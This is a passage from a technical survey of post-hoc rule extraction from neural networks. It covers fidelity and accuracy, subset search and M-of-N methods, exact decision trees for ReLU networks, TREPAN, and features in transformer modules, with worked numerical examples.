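# Post-hoc rule-based explanations of neural network modules and their limits

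## What it means to describe part of a network with rules

A post-hoc rule-based explanation is a set of if-then statements, produced after training, that describes what a neural network or one part of it computes. Researchers write such explanations for networks that nobody designed to be readable. The practice is older than the language models to which people now apply it. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces it to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant wrote a routine that extracted rules from a simple network to explain an expert system's inferences. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and finds many methods in the 1990s, then a decline, then a revival. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of networks' internal mechanisms),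 places some early rule-extraction work in the same history as current attempts to trace computations through large language models.

### Neurons, weights and modules

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function σ:

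a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The activation function may be a threshold, which gives 1 for a total above zero and 0 otherwise; the logistic curve, which maps the total into the range from 0 to 1; or the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative totals with zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, while the activations change from one input to the next.

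A neural network is hard to understand as a whole, even though each step of its arithmetic is clear. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives three reasons. Even the networks of that time had hundreds or thousands of weights and biases. The hidden neurons, those between input and output, combine several inputs, so the effect of one input depends on the values of others. And a property that matters to a human reader may correspond to a pattern across many hidden neurons instead of a single one.

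A module is any part of a trained network treated as a unit with inputs and outputs. It can be a neuron, a layer, an attention head, a group of neurons, or the whole network. Most modules take as input a list of activations from earlier layers, not the text or image that a user supplies.

### What counts as a rule

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines a rule as a statement of the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), which means that if the input x satisfies the condition φ, then the output N(x) satisfies the condition ψ. The rule is true only if this holds for every input. Wurm defines rules for whole networks, but the definition also applies to a module if N stands for the module and x for its input.

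One of Craven's examples is small enough to show the main forms. It is a single threshold neuron with five inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. It outputs y = 1 exactly when 6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ − 4x₅ is greater than 9. The fourth input has no effect. Craven gives three rules that together describe the neuron without error:

- if x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1, then y = 1
- if x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₅ = 0, then y = 1
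- if x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1 and x₅ = 0, then y = 1

The second rule is true because the first two inputs contribute 10, the bias brings the total to 1, and with x₅ off, no other input can lower it. Without the condition on x₅, the rule would be false, because turning x₅ on while x₃ is off lowers the total to −3.

These rules are axis-aligned (Wurm's term is "propositional"), meaning that each condition concerns only one input. For continuous inputs, the conditions become intervals. If the five inputs could take any value between 0 and 1, for example, then x₁ ≥ 0.95, x₂ ≥ 0.95 and x₅ ≤ 0.1 would still guarantee y = 1. Each such rule covers a box, but this neuron's true boundary is slanted, so a finite set of boxes can only approximate it in steps.

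An oblique rule avoids the staircase because its conditions are half-spaces, each containing all the points on one side of a plane. The inequality 6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ − 4x₅ > 9 is already such a condition, so a single oblique rule describes the neuron perfectly. But this rule just restates the neuron's weights, and an exact description does not necessarily explain what it describes.

An M-of-N rule requires at least M of N conditions to hold. For this neuron, y = 1 if x₁ = 1 and at least two of the three conditions x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 and x₅ = 0 hold. This rule replaces Craven's three, and it works because the three inputs in the count have weights of equal size. Wurm proves that axis-aligned rules are a special case of oblique rules, which are a special case of M-of-N rules.

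Graded rules don't give a sharp yes or no. Fuzzy rules in the older literature take the form "if x₁ is high and x₅ is low, then y is high", which is too vague to be true or false. Wurm makes this precise as a statement about monotonicity, that raising x₁ and lowering x₅ never lowers the output. The signs of the weights guarantee this for Craven's neuron. Replacing the threshold with a logistic curve grades the output as well, so that a total of 5 gives 0.99, a total of 1 gives 0.73 and a total of −1 gives 0.27. A crisp rule treats the first two totals the same, although the second is much closer to the threshold.

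### Fidelity, accuracy, coverage and comprehensibility

Fidelity is how often a description gives the same output as the module, on a stated set of inputs. Accuracy is how often it gives the correct answer. Zhou writes the two as

fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

where f_R is the function that the rules compute, f_N the function that the network computes, and h the correct answer. The formulas differ by one symbol, and people confuse them easily. The invented table below has ten inputs, one module and two rule sets.

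| Input | Correct answer | Module | Rule set A | Rule set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fidelity | | | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy | | 60% | 50% | 90% |

Rule set A is faithful to the module but inaccurate, while rule set B is accurate but less faithful. Writing better rules would not remove this conflict, because the module is wrong on input 4. A rule set must either repeat that mistake and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Rules with 100% fidelity would have the same accuracy as the module, 60%.

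Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and attributes it to researchers confusing two goals. Accuracy matters to someone who uses a network only to obtain a readable classifier, while someone who wants to know how the network works should care about fidelity and should not count it as a success when the rules outperform the network. Rule set B is therefore the worse description of the module, because a person relying on it would expect the module to handle inputs 4, 5 and 9 correctly, and the module fails on all three. For most hidden neurons, accuracy is not even defined, since nobody has specified what the correct activation would be.

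Coverage, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues call completeness, is the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies. Craven's neuron has 32 possible inputs and outputs 1 on eight of them, so the three rules cover 25% of inputs. Adding a default rule ("otherwise y = 0") raises coverage to 100%. A fidelity figure needs a baseline because even the description "y is always 0", which has no conditions, agrees with the neuron on 24 of the 32 inputs, a fidelity of 75%.

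Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand the description, and researchers mostly measure it by size. Craven counts the conditions in a decision tree, with an M-of-N test counting as N conditions. By that measure, the three conjunctive rules have nine conditions and the M-of-N version has four. Making a description smaller can reduce its fidelity. Dropping the first of the three rules leaves six conditions plus the default, and the description still agrees with the neuron on 30 of 32 inputs. Size is only a proxy for comprehensibility, because even a two-condition rule doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what the two inputs represent.

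### Where the rules come from

In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), Andrews, Diederich and Tickle sorted extraction methods by how much of the network's interior each one uses. Later surveys have mostly kept this division.

Decompositional methods derive rules for each unit from its weights and activations, then merge them. Craven illustrates this with a network of three hidden neurons. The first is active if x₁ and x₂ are on, the second if x₂, x₃ and x₄ are on, and the third if x₅ is on. The output neuron is active if any of the three is. Substituting the hidden neurons' rules into the output neuron's rule gives rules that run directly from inputs to output. Describing a neuron as "on" or "off" needs care because these methods assume, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues note, that activations take discrete values after training.

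Pedagogical methods treat the module as a black box and fit rules to its inputs and outputs. According to *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018), their advantage is that they apply to any model, regardless of how it is built. Mixed (or "eclectic") methods also fit rules to the module's behaviour, but they use knowledge of its architecture or weights to do so.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Zhou classifies Thrun's validity interval analysis as pedagogical, presumably because its rules link inputs directly to outputs. But according to Craven, the method passes ranges of activations forwards and backwards through the layers, which requires the weights. It is therefore not pedagogical if the term means using inputs and outputs alone. A method can still be pedagogical with respect to a module deep inside a network, even though recording that module's inputs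 and outputs requires access to the network's interior.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers all the inputs a module can receive, while a local one covers a single input or its neighbourhood. For the input in which only x₁ and x₂ are on, a local explanation of Craven's neuron is that these two are enough to activate it as long as x₅ stays off. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* describes local explanations as more faithful, which is unsurprising because they have to fit far fewer inputs. Craven's older work instead uses "global" for rules that run straight from inputs to outputs and "local" for the unit-by-unit approach.

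### Modules inside a language model

The rules so far took for granted that the inputs have names. Inside a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, they do not. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Its layers come in pairs: an attention layer, which passes information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary neurons that processes each token separately. Each adds its output to the vectors H:

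H′ = H + Attention(H), and then H_next = H′ + MLP(H′)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Because layers communicate by addition, multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of a later one gives the direct linear connection between them, called the virtual weights. The stream has no preferred axes, because rotating it along with every matrix that touches it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. An axis-aligned condition, such as one on the 412th number in the stream, therefore singles out nothing in particular. Useful conditions have to concern directions, so they are oblique.

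An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. From the vector x at each position a head computes a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. For position i it takes the dot product of the query with the key of every position j up to and including i, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)

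In practice, models also divide the attention scores by a constant. The head then adds W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j to the residual stream at position i. Queries and keys determine where the head moves information from, and values determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable. A rule for a head may describe either one.

MLP neurons pose a different difficulty because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction that stands for one property of the input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the activation vector as h = f₁w₁ + … + f_d w_d, where each feature has a direction w_i and a value f_i. Suppose three features share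 two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, with value 1, measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along each of the others gives −0.5, which a rectifier sets to zero. If the first two are both present with value 1, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. This error is called interference, and it stays tolerable while features are sparse, meaning that few occur at once. Small artificial networks store features this way, but for trained language models superposition remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not settle the question because, as Shi and colleagues point out, rotating non-overlapping features also produces them.

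A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a small network, trained separately, that reconstructs an activation vector from a short list of active features. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as

W_dec σ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h

The autoencoder has far more hidden units than h has dimensions, and training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given input. Each hidden unit is a candidate feature, which people or programs label by examining the texts that activate it. A transcoder has the same formula but reconstructs an MLP's output from the MLP's input. This makes it a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate a module's computation, whereas the autoencoder only decomposes a state. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two on a model built so that the true components of each MLP output are known. The transcoder's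 directions were closer to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher than the autoencoder's.

The rules in φ are written in terms of features, as in "if the feature for French text is active, then …". These features are themselves approximate. Ladner and Althoff swapped single words for synonyms and compared the twenty most active features before and after. For a transcoder on Google's Gemma 2 2B, the average overlap (shared features divided by all features in either set) fell to 0.57, and to 0.31 when a language model paraphrased the sentence. Some of this instability may come from the underlying models, since in one test 21% of the single-synonym swaps changed the model's next-token prediction.

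Features have not made neurons obsolete as units of description. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found that in late layers, roughly half or more of all feature activations came from features that closely match a single MLP neuron. These features also tended to reappear when they retrained the transcoder from a different random start. The remaining features included many readable concepts but varied more from run to run.

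Three questions apply to any rule summary, whatever the module and vocabulary. The first is whether someone derived it from the weights of individual units or by fitting a simpler model to recorded behaviour. The second is how far to trust it, since agreement on a sample of inputs is not proof and Wurm shows that a full check is computationally hard in general. The third is what the weights add to the evidence from behaviour, since some of the connections they contain, the interference weights, exist only because features overlap.

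## Deriving rules from the weights of individual units

The weights of a threshold neuron determine exactly which combinations of inputs switch it on. The oldest decompositional methods, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues call subset-type algorithms, list those combinations and write each one as a rule. Later methods are mostly attempts to speed up the search for these combinations or to avoid it.

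### Subset search on one neuron

Suppose a neuron has four inputs a, b, c and d, each either 0 or 1, with weights 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and −1.0. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 3.5. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe a version of subset search that handles positive and negative weights separately. It first looks for sets of positively weighted inputs that exceed the threshold by themselves. No single input is enough here, but four sets are:

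| Inputs that are on | Sum with d off | Sum with d on |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| a, c | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| b, c | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| a, b, c | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The search then checks whether the negative weights can cancel the surplus. Turning d on brings every pair below 3.5 but leaves the full set above it, so the pairs need an extra condition and the full set does not:

- if a and b and not d, then the output is 1
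- if a and c and not d, then the output is 1
- if b and c and not d, then the output is 1
- if a and b and c, then the output is 1

The neuron is on if at least two of a, b and c are on and d is off, or if a, b and c are all on. With a default of 0 for everything else, these rules match the neuron on all 16 input combinations. A search that kept only the smallest sufficient sets would miss the fourth rule and wrongly predict 0 when all four inputs are on.

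The main problem is that the number of possible sets doubles with each added input. A neuron with n inputs has 2^n sets, which is 16 for this neuron, about a million for 20 inputs and about a trillion for 40. Researchers have therefore limited the search. According to Towell and Shavlik, Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule in 1988 and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 output neurons. Towell and Shavlik capped the number of sets instead. With either limit, the search can miss combinations that activate the neuron.

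Subset search also assumes that every input is fully on or fully off. That holds for binary data but not for hidden neurons with a logistic activation function. If a and b are hidden neurons that reach only 0.8 when "on", they contribute 3.2 instead of 4.0, and the first rule is false. Towell and Shavlik suggest making the logistic curve steeper to move activations towards 0 or 1, but the rules then describe the changed network, not the original.

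### Grouping similar weights into M-of-N rules

Three of the four rules above differ only in which two of a, b and c they mention. Towell and Shavlik noticed such families in the output of subset search and designed a method, called MofN, to find them directly. It treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable and processes the network in six steps:

1. Cluster each neuron's weights, repeatedly merging the two closest clusters until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
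2. Replace every weight with the average of its cluster.
3. Drop the clusters that do not matter. An exact test drops a cluster if it can never change whether the sum exceeds the threshold. A second, heuristic test drops it if zeroing it makes no real difference to the neuron on any training example.
4. Retrain the thresholds with the remaining weights frozen, to repair some of the damage.
5. Write each neuron as a weighted count of conditions compared with a threshold.
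6. Replace the weighted count with plain M-of-N rules where a few are enough.

Towell and Shavlik illustrate the last step with a neuron that is on when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. Three rules replace this formula: the neuron is on if two conditions in the first group are true, if one in the first and two in the second are true, or if all three in the second are true. If the replacement would take more than five rules, the method keeps the weighted formula. Because the method never enumerates subsets, its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links to each neuron instead of exponentially.

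For the neuron with inputs a to d, clustering puts 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 together and leaves −1.0 alone. After averaging, the neuron is on if

2.0 × (number of a, b, c that are on) − 1.0 × d > 3.5

This rule is still exact because averaging changes no sum by more than 0.1, and none of the original sums lies between 3.1 and 3.9. If the threshold were 3.95, averaging would make the rule wrong, because inputs b and c have a true sum of 3.9 and would not activate the neuron, but the averaged weights would give them 4.0. The clustering distance is also somewhat arbitrary. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by ten doesn't change a threshold neuron's behaviour, but it would put 19, 20 and 21 in separate clusters.

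Dropping the weight on d does more damage. The exact test would keep it, because d decides the outcome whenever exactly two of the other inputs are on. But if the training data contain no such case with d on, the heuristic test discards it. The resulting rule, "at least two of a, b and c", is wrong on three of the 16 possible inputs, but its fidelity on the training data is perfect and so does not reveal the errors. Retraining the threshold cannot fix them, because without d the rule cannot distinguish a and b alone from a, b and d together. Raising the threshold until both give 0 only replaces the three errors with three others.

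Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that there is no limit to the ways extracted rules can differ from a reasonably complex network unless the rules copy each neuron and its links exactly. They attribute most of the errors to the combined effect of many small weights that the rules leave out.

Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on networks trained for two DNA problems. One was to recognise promoters, short sequences that start the expression of a gene. The other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries where cells cut out superfluous DNA. Unusually, they had built the networks from textbook biological rules before training them, so many hidden neurons began with a name and a meaning, such as "minus35" for a binding site about 35 positions before the start of the gene. The table compares the rules with the networks on the training examples.

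| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, subset search | 87% | 86% |
| Fidelity, MofN | 99% | 93% |
| Number of rules, subset search | 322 | 364 |
| Agreement where the network is wrong, subset search | 24% | 38% |
| Agreement where the network is wrong, MofN | 10% | 31% |

MofN was more faithful overall and far more compact. It reduced a promoter network of about 3,000 links to nine rules. Five of the nine are still weighted formulas, however, and Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky". They still learned from the rules that the network had learned to ignore the textbook conditions on the twist of the DNA helix, which other learning methods also mostly discarded.

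The last two rows matter most for understanding a network's mistakes. The promoter problem has only two possible answers, so the MofN rules were right whenever they disagreed with a wrong network, and they corrected about nine in ten of its errors. They were also more accurate than the network on new splice-junction examples. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to overfitting, since dropping weak links removes accidental patterns that the network learned from its training data. Their experiments on artificial problems support this. Networks that were perfect on the training examples failed on others because of spurious weak links, while the rules extracted from them were correct on every example. By Zhou's distinction between fidelity and accuracy, the rules are more accurate than the networks but less faithful to them, because they don't reproduce the networks' errors.

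### Chaining rules through the layers

Substituting each neuron's rules into those of the next layer connects the network's inputs to its output, but it also multiplies the rules. Suppose a, b, c and d are neurons of the same kind as the example, each with four inputs, four rules for being on and six for being off. The rule "a and b and not d" then expands into 4 × 4 × 6 = 96 rules about those inputs, and so do the rules for the other two pairs. The rule "a and b and c" expands into 64, for a total of 352. If the inputs to a, b, c and d are also neurons of this kind, the total rises to about 110 million. In real networks, neurons share inputs, which makes some combinations redundant or contradictory, but a method still has to find these combinations in order to delete them.

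In 2016, Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen published DeepRED, an attempt to make chaining work for networks with several hidden layers. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe it as an extension of an earlier method, CRED, that approximates each hidden and output neuron with a decision tree. DeepRED extracts rules for all the layers, merges them and prunes unimportant inputs. A successor, REM-D, merges the rules as soon as it generates them, which saves time and memory. The running time of both methods can still grow exponentially with network depth and training set size. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik designed ECLAIRE (2021) to avoid this growth.

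These methods still work neuron by neuron, but they record each neuron's inputs and outputs on a sample of data and fit a tree to them, rather than computing rules from the weights. This makes large networks manageable and removes the need for strictly on-or-off activations. However, even a single neuron's rule is now an estimate from a sample.

ECLAIRE's final rules run directly from inputs to the predicted class, with no mention of hidden neurons. The alternative is to keep the intermediate steps. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, do this by turning a network into a logic program, a chain of rules in which the conclusion of one rule can be a condition of another. Their small example is a network with two binary inputs, hidden layers of four and two neurons, and one output, trained to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The method starts at the output and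 works backwards:

1. It fits rules that predict the class from the activations of the second hidden layer. The class is 0 if the first neuron of that layer is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise.
2. It treats this condition as a new yes-or-no target and fits rules for it from the first hidden layer. The condition holds if the second neuron there is at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
3. It fits rules for these two conditions from the inputs. The first holds if both inputs are 0, and the second if both are 1.

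Read from the bottom up, the chain correctly gives class 0 when the inputs are equal. It has only six rules because the method doesn't have to multiply them out. The intermediate terms are the weak point because they can be hard to translate into statements about the inputs. In this tiny network, the rules below "second neuron at most 0.223" translate it into "both inputs are 0", but a hidden neuron in a larger network may have no such short translation. The promoter network avoided this problem only because Towell and Shavlik had named its neurons in advance.

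The thresholds are also less informative than they look. On the four possible inputs, the neuron in step 1 takes the values −0.441 and −0.372 for class 0, and −0.231 and 0.521 for class 1. Any threshold from −0.372 up to just below −0.231 separates the classes equally well, so the exact number comes from the tree-fitting program, not the network's weights. The rules omit the other neuron in that layer, even though it also feeds the output.

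Trieu and Son evaluated the method on two artificial datasets with ten features each. The class is the XOR of the first two features in one dataset and the first three in the other, after rounding each feature to 0 or 1. The table shows accuracy, with ranges across five networks per dataset.

| | Two-feature XOR | Three-feature XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 95.1–96.3% | 90.3–92.3% |
| xDNN(ASP) rules | 92.6–94.0% | 80.7–83.4% |
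| ECLAIRE rules | 91.8 ± 2.6% | – |
| Decision tree fitted directly to the data | 84.4% | 52.3% |

The ECLAIRE figure comes from its own paper, which used a network with three hidden layers instead of one, so it can't be ranked closely against the others. Trieu and Son also ran ECLAIRE on their own two-feature networks, where ECLAIRE's rules were less accurate than their own in all five cases and much less stable. For one network, ECLAIRE's accuracy ranged from about 65% to 99.5%, depending on which fifth of the data they held out for testing. In the last row, a tree fitted without the network's help does much worse than the extracted rules, which is the best evidence that the rules contain something the network had learned. But on the harder dataset, the rules are 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the networks.

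None of these numbers measures fidelity. Trieu and Son use the word for a comparison of the two accuracies, not for how often the rules agree with the network. With two classes, a network and a rule set that are each 90% accurate agree on every input if they make the same mistakes, but on only 80% if none of their mistakes overlap. For the most accurate two-feature network, at 96.3%, and its rules, at 94.0%, agreement could be from 90.3% to 97.7%. For the three-feature network with the most accurate rules, it could be from 75.3% to 91.5%. The algorithm also fits its topmost rules to the correct labels in the training data rather than to the network's outputs, which pulls the rules away from the network wherever the network is wrong.

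Trieu and Son also used the rules to guide the design of a smaller network. Only a small fraction of the 128 hidden neurons appeared often in their three-feature rules, so they trained a new network with ten. It reached 92.1% accuracy, about the same as the original's 91.9%. Ten neurons are therefore enough for the task, but testing whether the other 118 did anything in the original network would require removing them from that network and measuring the effect.

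### Exact trees for ReLU networks

Networks built from rectifiers (ReLU) can be converted into rules without any approximation. A rectifier either outputs zero or passes its total through unchanged. Once it is known which neurons are on, each layer only multiplies, adds and sets some fixed entries to zero. For a network with one hidden layer, let D be a matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on and zeros everywhere else. The output is

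y = W₂ D (W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

The right-hand side is a linear function of x plus a constant. This formula holds for every input that produces the same activation pattern, meaning the same set of neurons switched on. Each neuron contributes one inequality, w·x + b > 0 if it is on and w·x + b ≤ 0 if it is off, which is an oblique condition. In a deeper network, the same substitution works layer by layer. A decision tree can therefore test the neurons one at a time and give the correct linear formula at each leaf.

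Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, prove this equivalence for controllers, which are networks that choose one of several actions by taking the largest output. Their smallest example has one hidden neuron, z = max(x, 0), and three outputs with values 0.001, 0 and z. If x ≤ 0, the first output is the largest. If x > 0, the first output is still the largest until x exceeds 0.001, after which the third is. The tree has three leaves, but two of them choose the same action, so it could be replaced by a single rule that chooses action 3 if x > 0.001 and action 1 otherwise. Chang and colleagues call their trees soft decision trees, but every input follows a single path through them.

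*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) shows how large such trees are in practice, using controllers for a simulated sheepdog. One set of networks had learned to collect stray sheep and the other to drive the flock to a target. Each network had four inputs, two hidden layers of five neurons and four outputs, one for each direction of movement. Nguyen and colleagues compared the exact tree with an ordinary axis-aligned tree, which the program C5.0 fitted to the network's behaviour, and with a tree from their own hybrid method, Extended C-Net. This method fits a tree to the last hidden layer and uses the weights to translate its conditions back to the inputs. The table gives averages, with fidelity measured on randomly sampled states.

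| | Rules, collecting | Fidelity, collecting | Rules, driving | Fidelity, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tree | 232 | 100% | 282 | 100% |
| Extended C-Net | 137 | 99.5% | 347 | 98.3% |
| Axis-aligned tree | 791 | 94.2% | 1,098 | 92.7% |

Oblique conditions clearly suit these networks better, since the axis-aligned trees are several times larger than the exact ones and still less faithful. But the exact trees are large for such small networks. Each rule has nine inequalities, so writing out the 232 rules takes about 2,100 inequalities, many of them repeated, whereas a fully connected network of this shape has only 79 weights and biases.

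The individual rules are also hard to read. For a network that detects human skin from the blue, green and red values of a pixel, Nguyen and colleagues give one exact rule with eleven inequalities, starting with −0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R > −5.23. The corresponding rule from the axis-aligned tree is B > 92, G ≤ 157 and R > 231. A person can picture the colours that the axis-aligned rule describes, but the exact rule is the network's own weights rearranged. Nguyen and colleagues make the exact rules easier to grasp by drawing the regions they cover as coloured maps. To do this, they hold some inputs fixed and plot the remaining two, so a map shows only a slice of the behaviour when there are many inputs.

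The tree quickly becomes too large if it has a branch for every combination of active and inactive neurons. Nguyen and colleagues needed about 2 seconds to convert a network with 10 hidden neurons, 34 minutes for 20 and 24 days for 30, so the time roughly doubled with each added neuron. But most of these combinations never occur. Ten neurons in one layer have 1,024 conceivable combinations, but with only two inputs, their boundaries are ten lines in a plane. Ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions, so at most 56 combinations can occur. Chang and colleagues therefore check each branch before creating it and skip those that no input can reach. For one of their controllers, which has two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, they calculate an upper bound of about 280,000 combinations, compared with 2^64 without the check. They converted all their controllers in under a minute.

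For a fixed depth and number of inputs, the bound grows polynomially with layer width, but the exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of layers. That exponent is manageable for a controller with two or four inputs but far too large for an MLP in a language model, where the input vector has thousands of entries.

The best-supported use of exact trees is automatic verification. Chang and colleagues checked whether controllers for two standard simulated tasks, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart, would reach a goal from every starting position in a given range. Using the tree instead of the network made the check up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for the cart. The tree speeds up the solver, whether or not a person can follow the rules, because it relates inputs directly to actions, without intermediate variables for the hidden neurons.

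To explain a single decision without building the whole tree, Nguyen and colleagues also run their method on one input at a time, recording which neurons are on and writing only the rule for that pattern. This took 0.0035 seconds on average, and the rule is exact for every input that satisfies its inequalities. In a network with many neurons, though, those inequalities may enclose such a small region that the rule covers little more than the original input.

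## Fitting rules to a module's observed behaviour

A pedagogical method fits rules to a record of the module's inputs and outputs, without using its weights. The rules can stay short even for a module with thousands of neurons, as long as its behaviour is simple or the user accepts some disagreement between the rules and the module. But the rules depend heavily on which inputs are recorded, because the method uses no other information about the module.

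### Growing a tree from queries

Ordinary decision-tree programs split the training examples on one condition, then split each part again, so the lower branches rest on very little data. A complete tree of depth four, for example, divides a dataset of 303 heart patients into 16 groups of about 19 each. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoid this shortage with an algorithm called TREPAN. The tree only has to imitate a network, and a network can classify any input, including an invented one. TREPAN therefore uses the network as an oracle, a source of as many labelled examples as it needs. It works as follows:

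1. Run the network on the training examples and use its outputs as the labels.
2. Among the nodes that could still grow, pick the one with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the current tree's fidelity on those inputs.
3. If fewer than 1,000 examples arrive at this node, invent more that satisfy every condition on the path to it, and run the network on them.
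4. Find the condition that best separates the network's classes, then try to improve it by turning it into an M-of-N condition.
5. Make a new branch a leaf if the network gives nearly all inputs there the same class.
6. Stop when no node is left to grow or the tree has 15 internal nodes.

The score in step 2 is used to expand the tree first where this can correct the most disagreement with the network. If 40% of inputs reach node A, where the tree agrees with the network 90% of the time, A's score is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If 10% reach node B, where the tree agrees half the time, B's score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so B is expanded first. The order matters because the tree may reach its size limit before every node has been expanded.

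In step 4, the search adds conditions one at a time. Each addition either keeps the number of conditions that must hold, turning 2-of-{a, b} into 2-of-{a, b, c}, or raises it, giving 3-of-{a, b, c}. Because the search is greedy, it can miss conditions that are useful only in combination. For step 5, Craven and Shavlik required 95% confidence that the network assigns at least 95% of the inputs at a node to one class.

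Step 3 is the weak point. TREPAN generates each input by drawing every feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data. This can produce a patient whose measurements are each ordinary but never occur together in a real person. The network still classifies this patient, and the tree has to fit that classification.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 neurons. The table compares TREPAN's trees with trees that C4.5, a standard program, fitted directly to the data. All figures are for test examples.

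| | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every problem, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer internal nodes, with an average of 10 on the protein-coding data compared with 155 for C4.5. TREPAN's average on that data rises to 36 if every condition inside the M-of-N tests is counted. By that count, TREPAN's trees were larger than C4.5's on the other three problems, with about 24 conditions compared with 11 on promoters.

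### Understanding a network or replacing it

How good these results are depends on whether the tree is meant to replace the network or to explain it. Zhou calls the first goal rule extraction "using" neural networks and the second rule extraction "for" neural networks. He considers replacement the main goal, because people choose a network when it is more accurate than the alternatives and would like to keep that accuracy in a readable form. He would drop fidelity when evaluating replacements and accuracy when evaluating explanations, but keep comprehensibility and consistency for both. Consistency means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way.

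TREPAN's trees worked well as replacements for the networks, losing at most three percentage points of accuracy, but they explained the networks well on only some problems. When there are two classes, the percentages in the table determine how many of the network's mistakes the tree repeats. On promoters, the network is wrong on 9.4% of examples, the tree is wrong on 12.4%, and they disagree on 14.3%. Both are therefore wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2 = 3.75% of examples, which is about 40% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation for heart disease gives about 90%. Someone using the trees to find where the network fails could therefore learn a lot on heart disease but would miss most of the failures on promoters.

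### Logical formulas for a single neuron

TREPAN could also imitate a hidden neuron, but its conditions would refer to the activations of other neurons, which have no names. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) avoids this problem by describing a neuron in terms of labelled properties of the input image or sentence. The module is then everything from the network's input up to that neuron.

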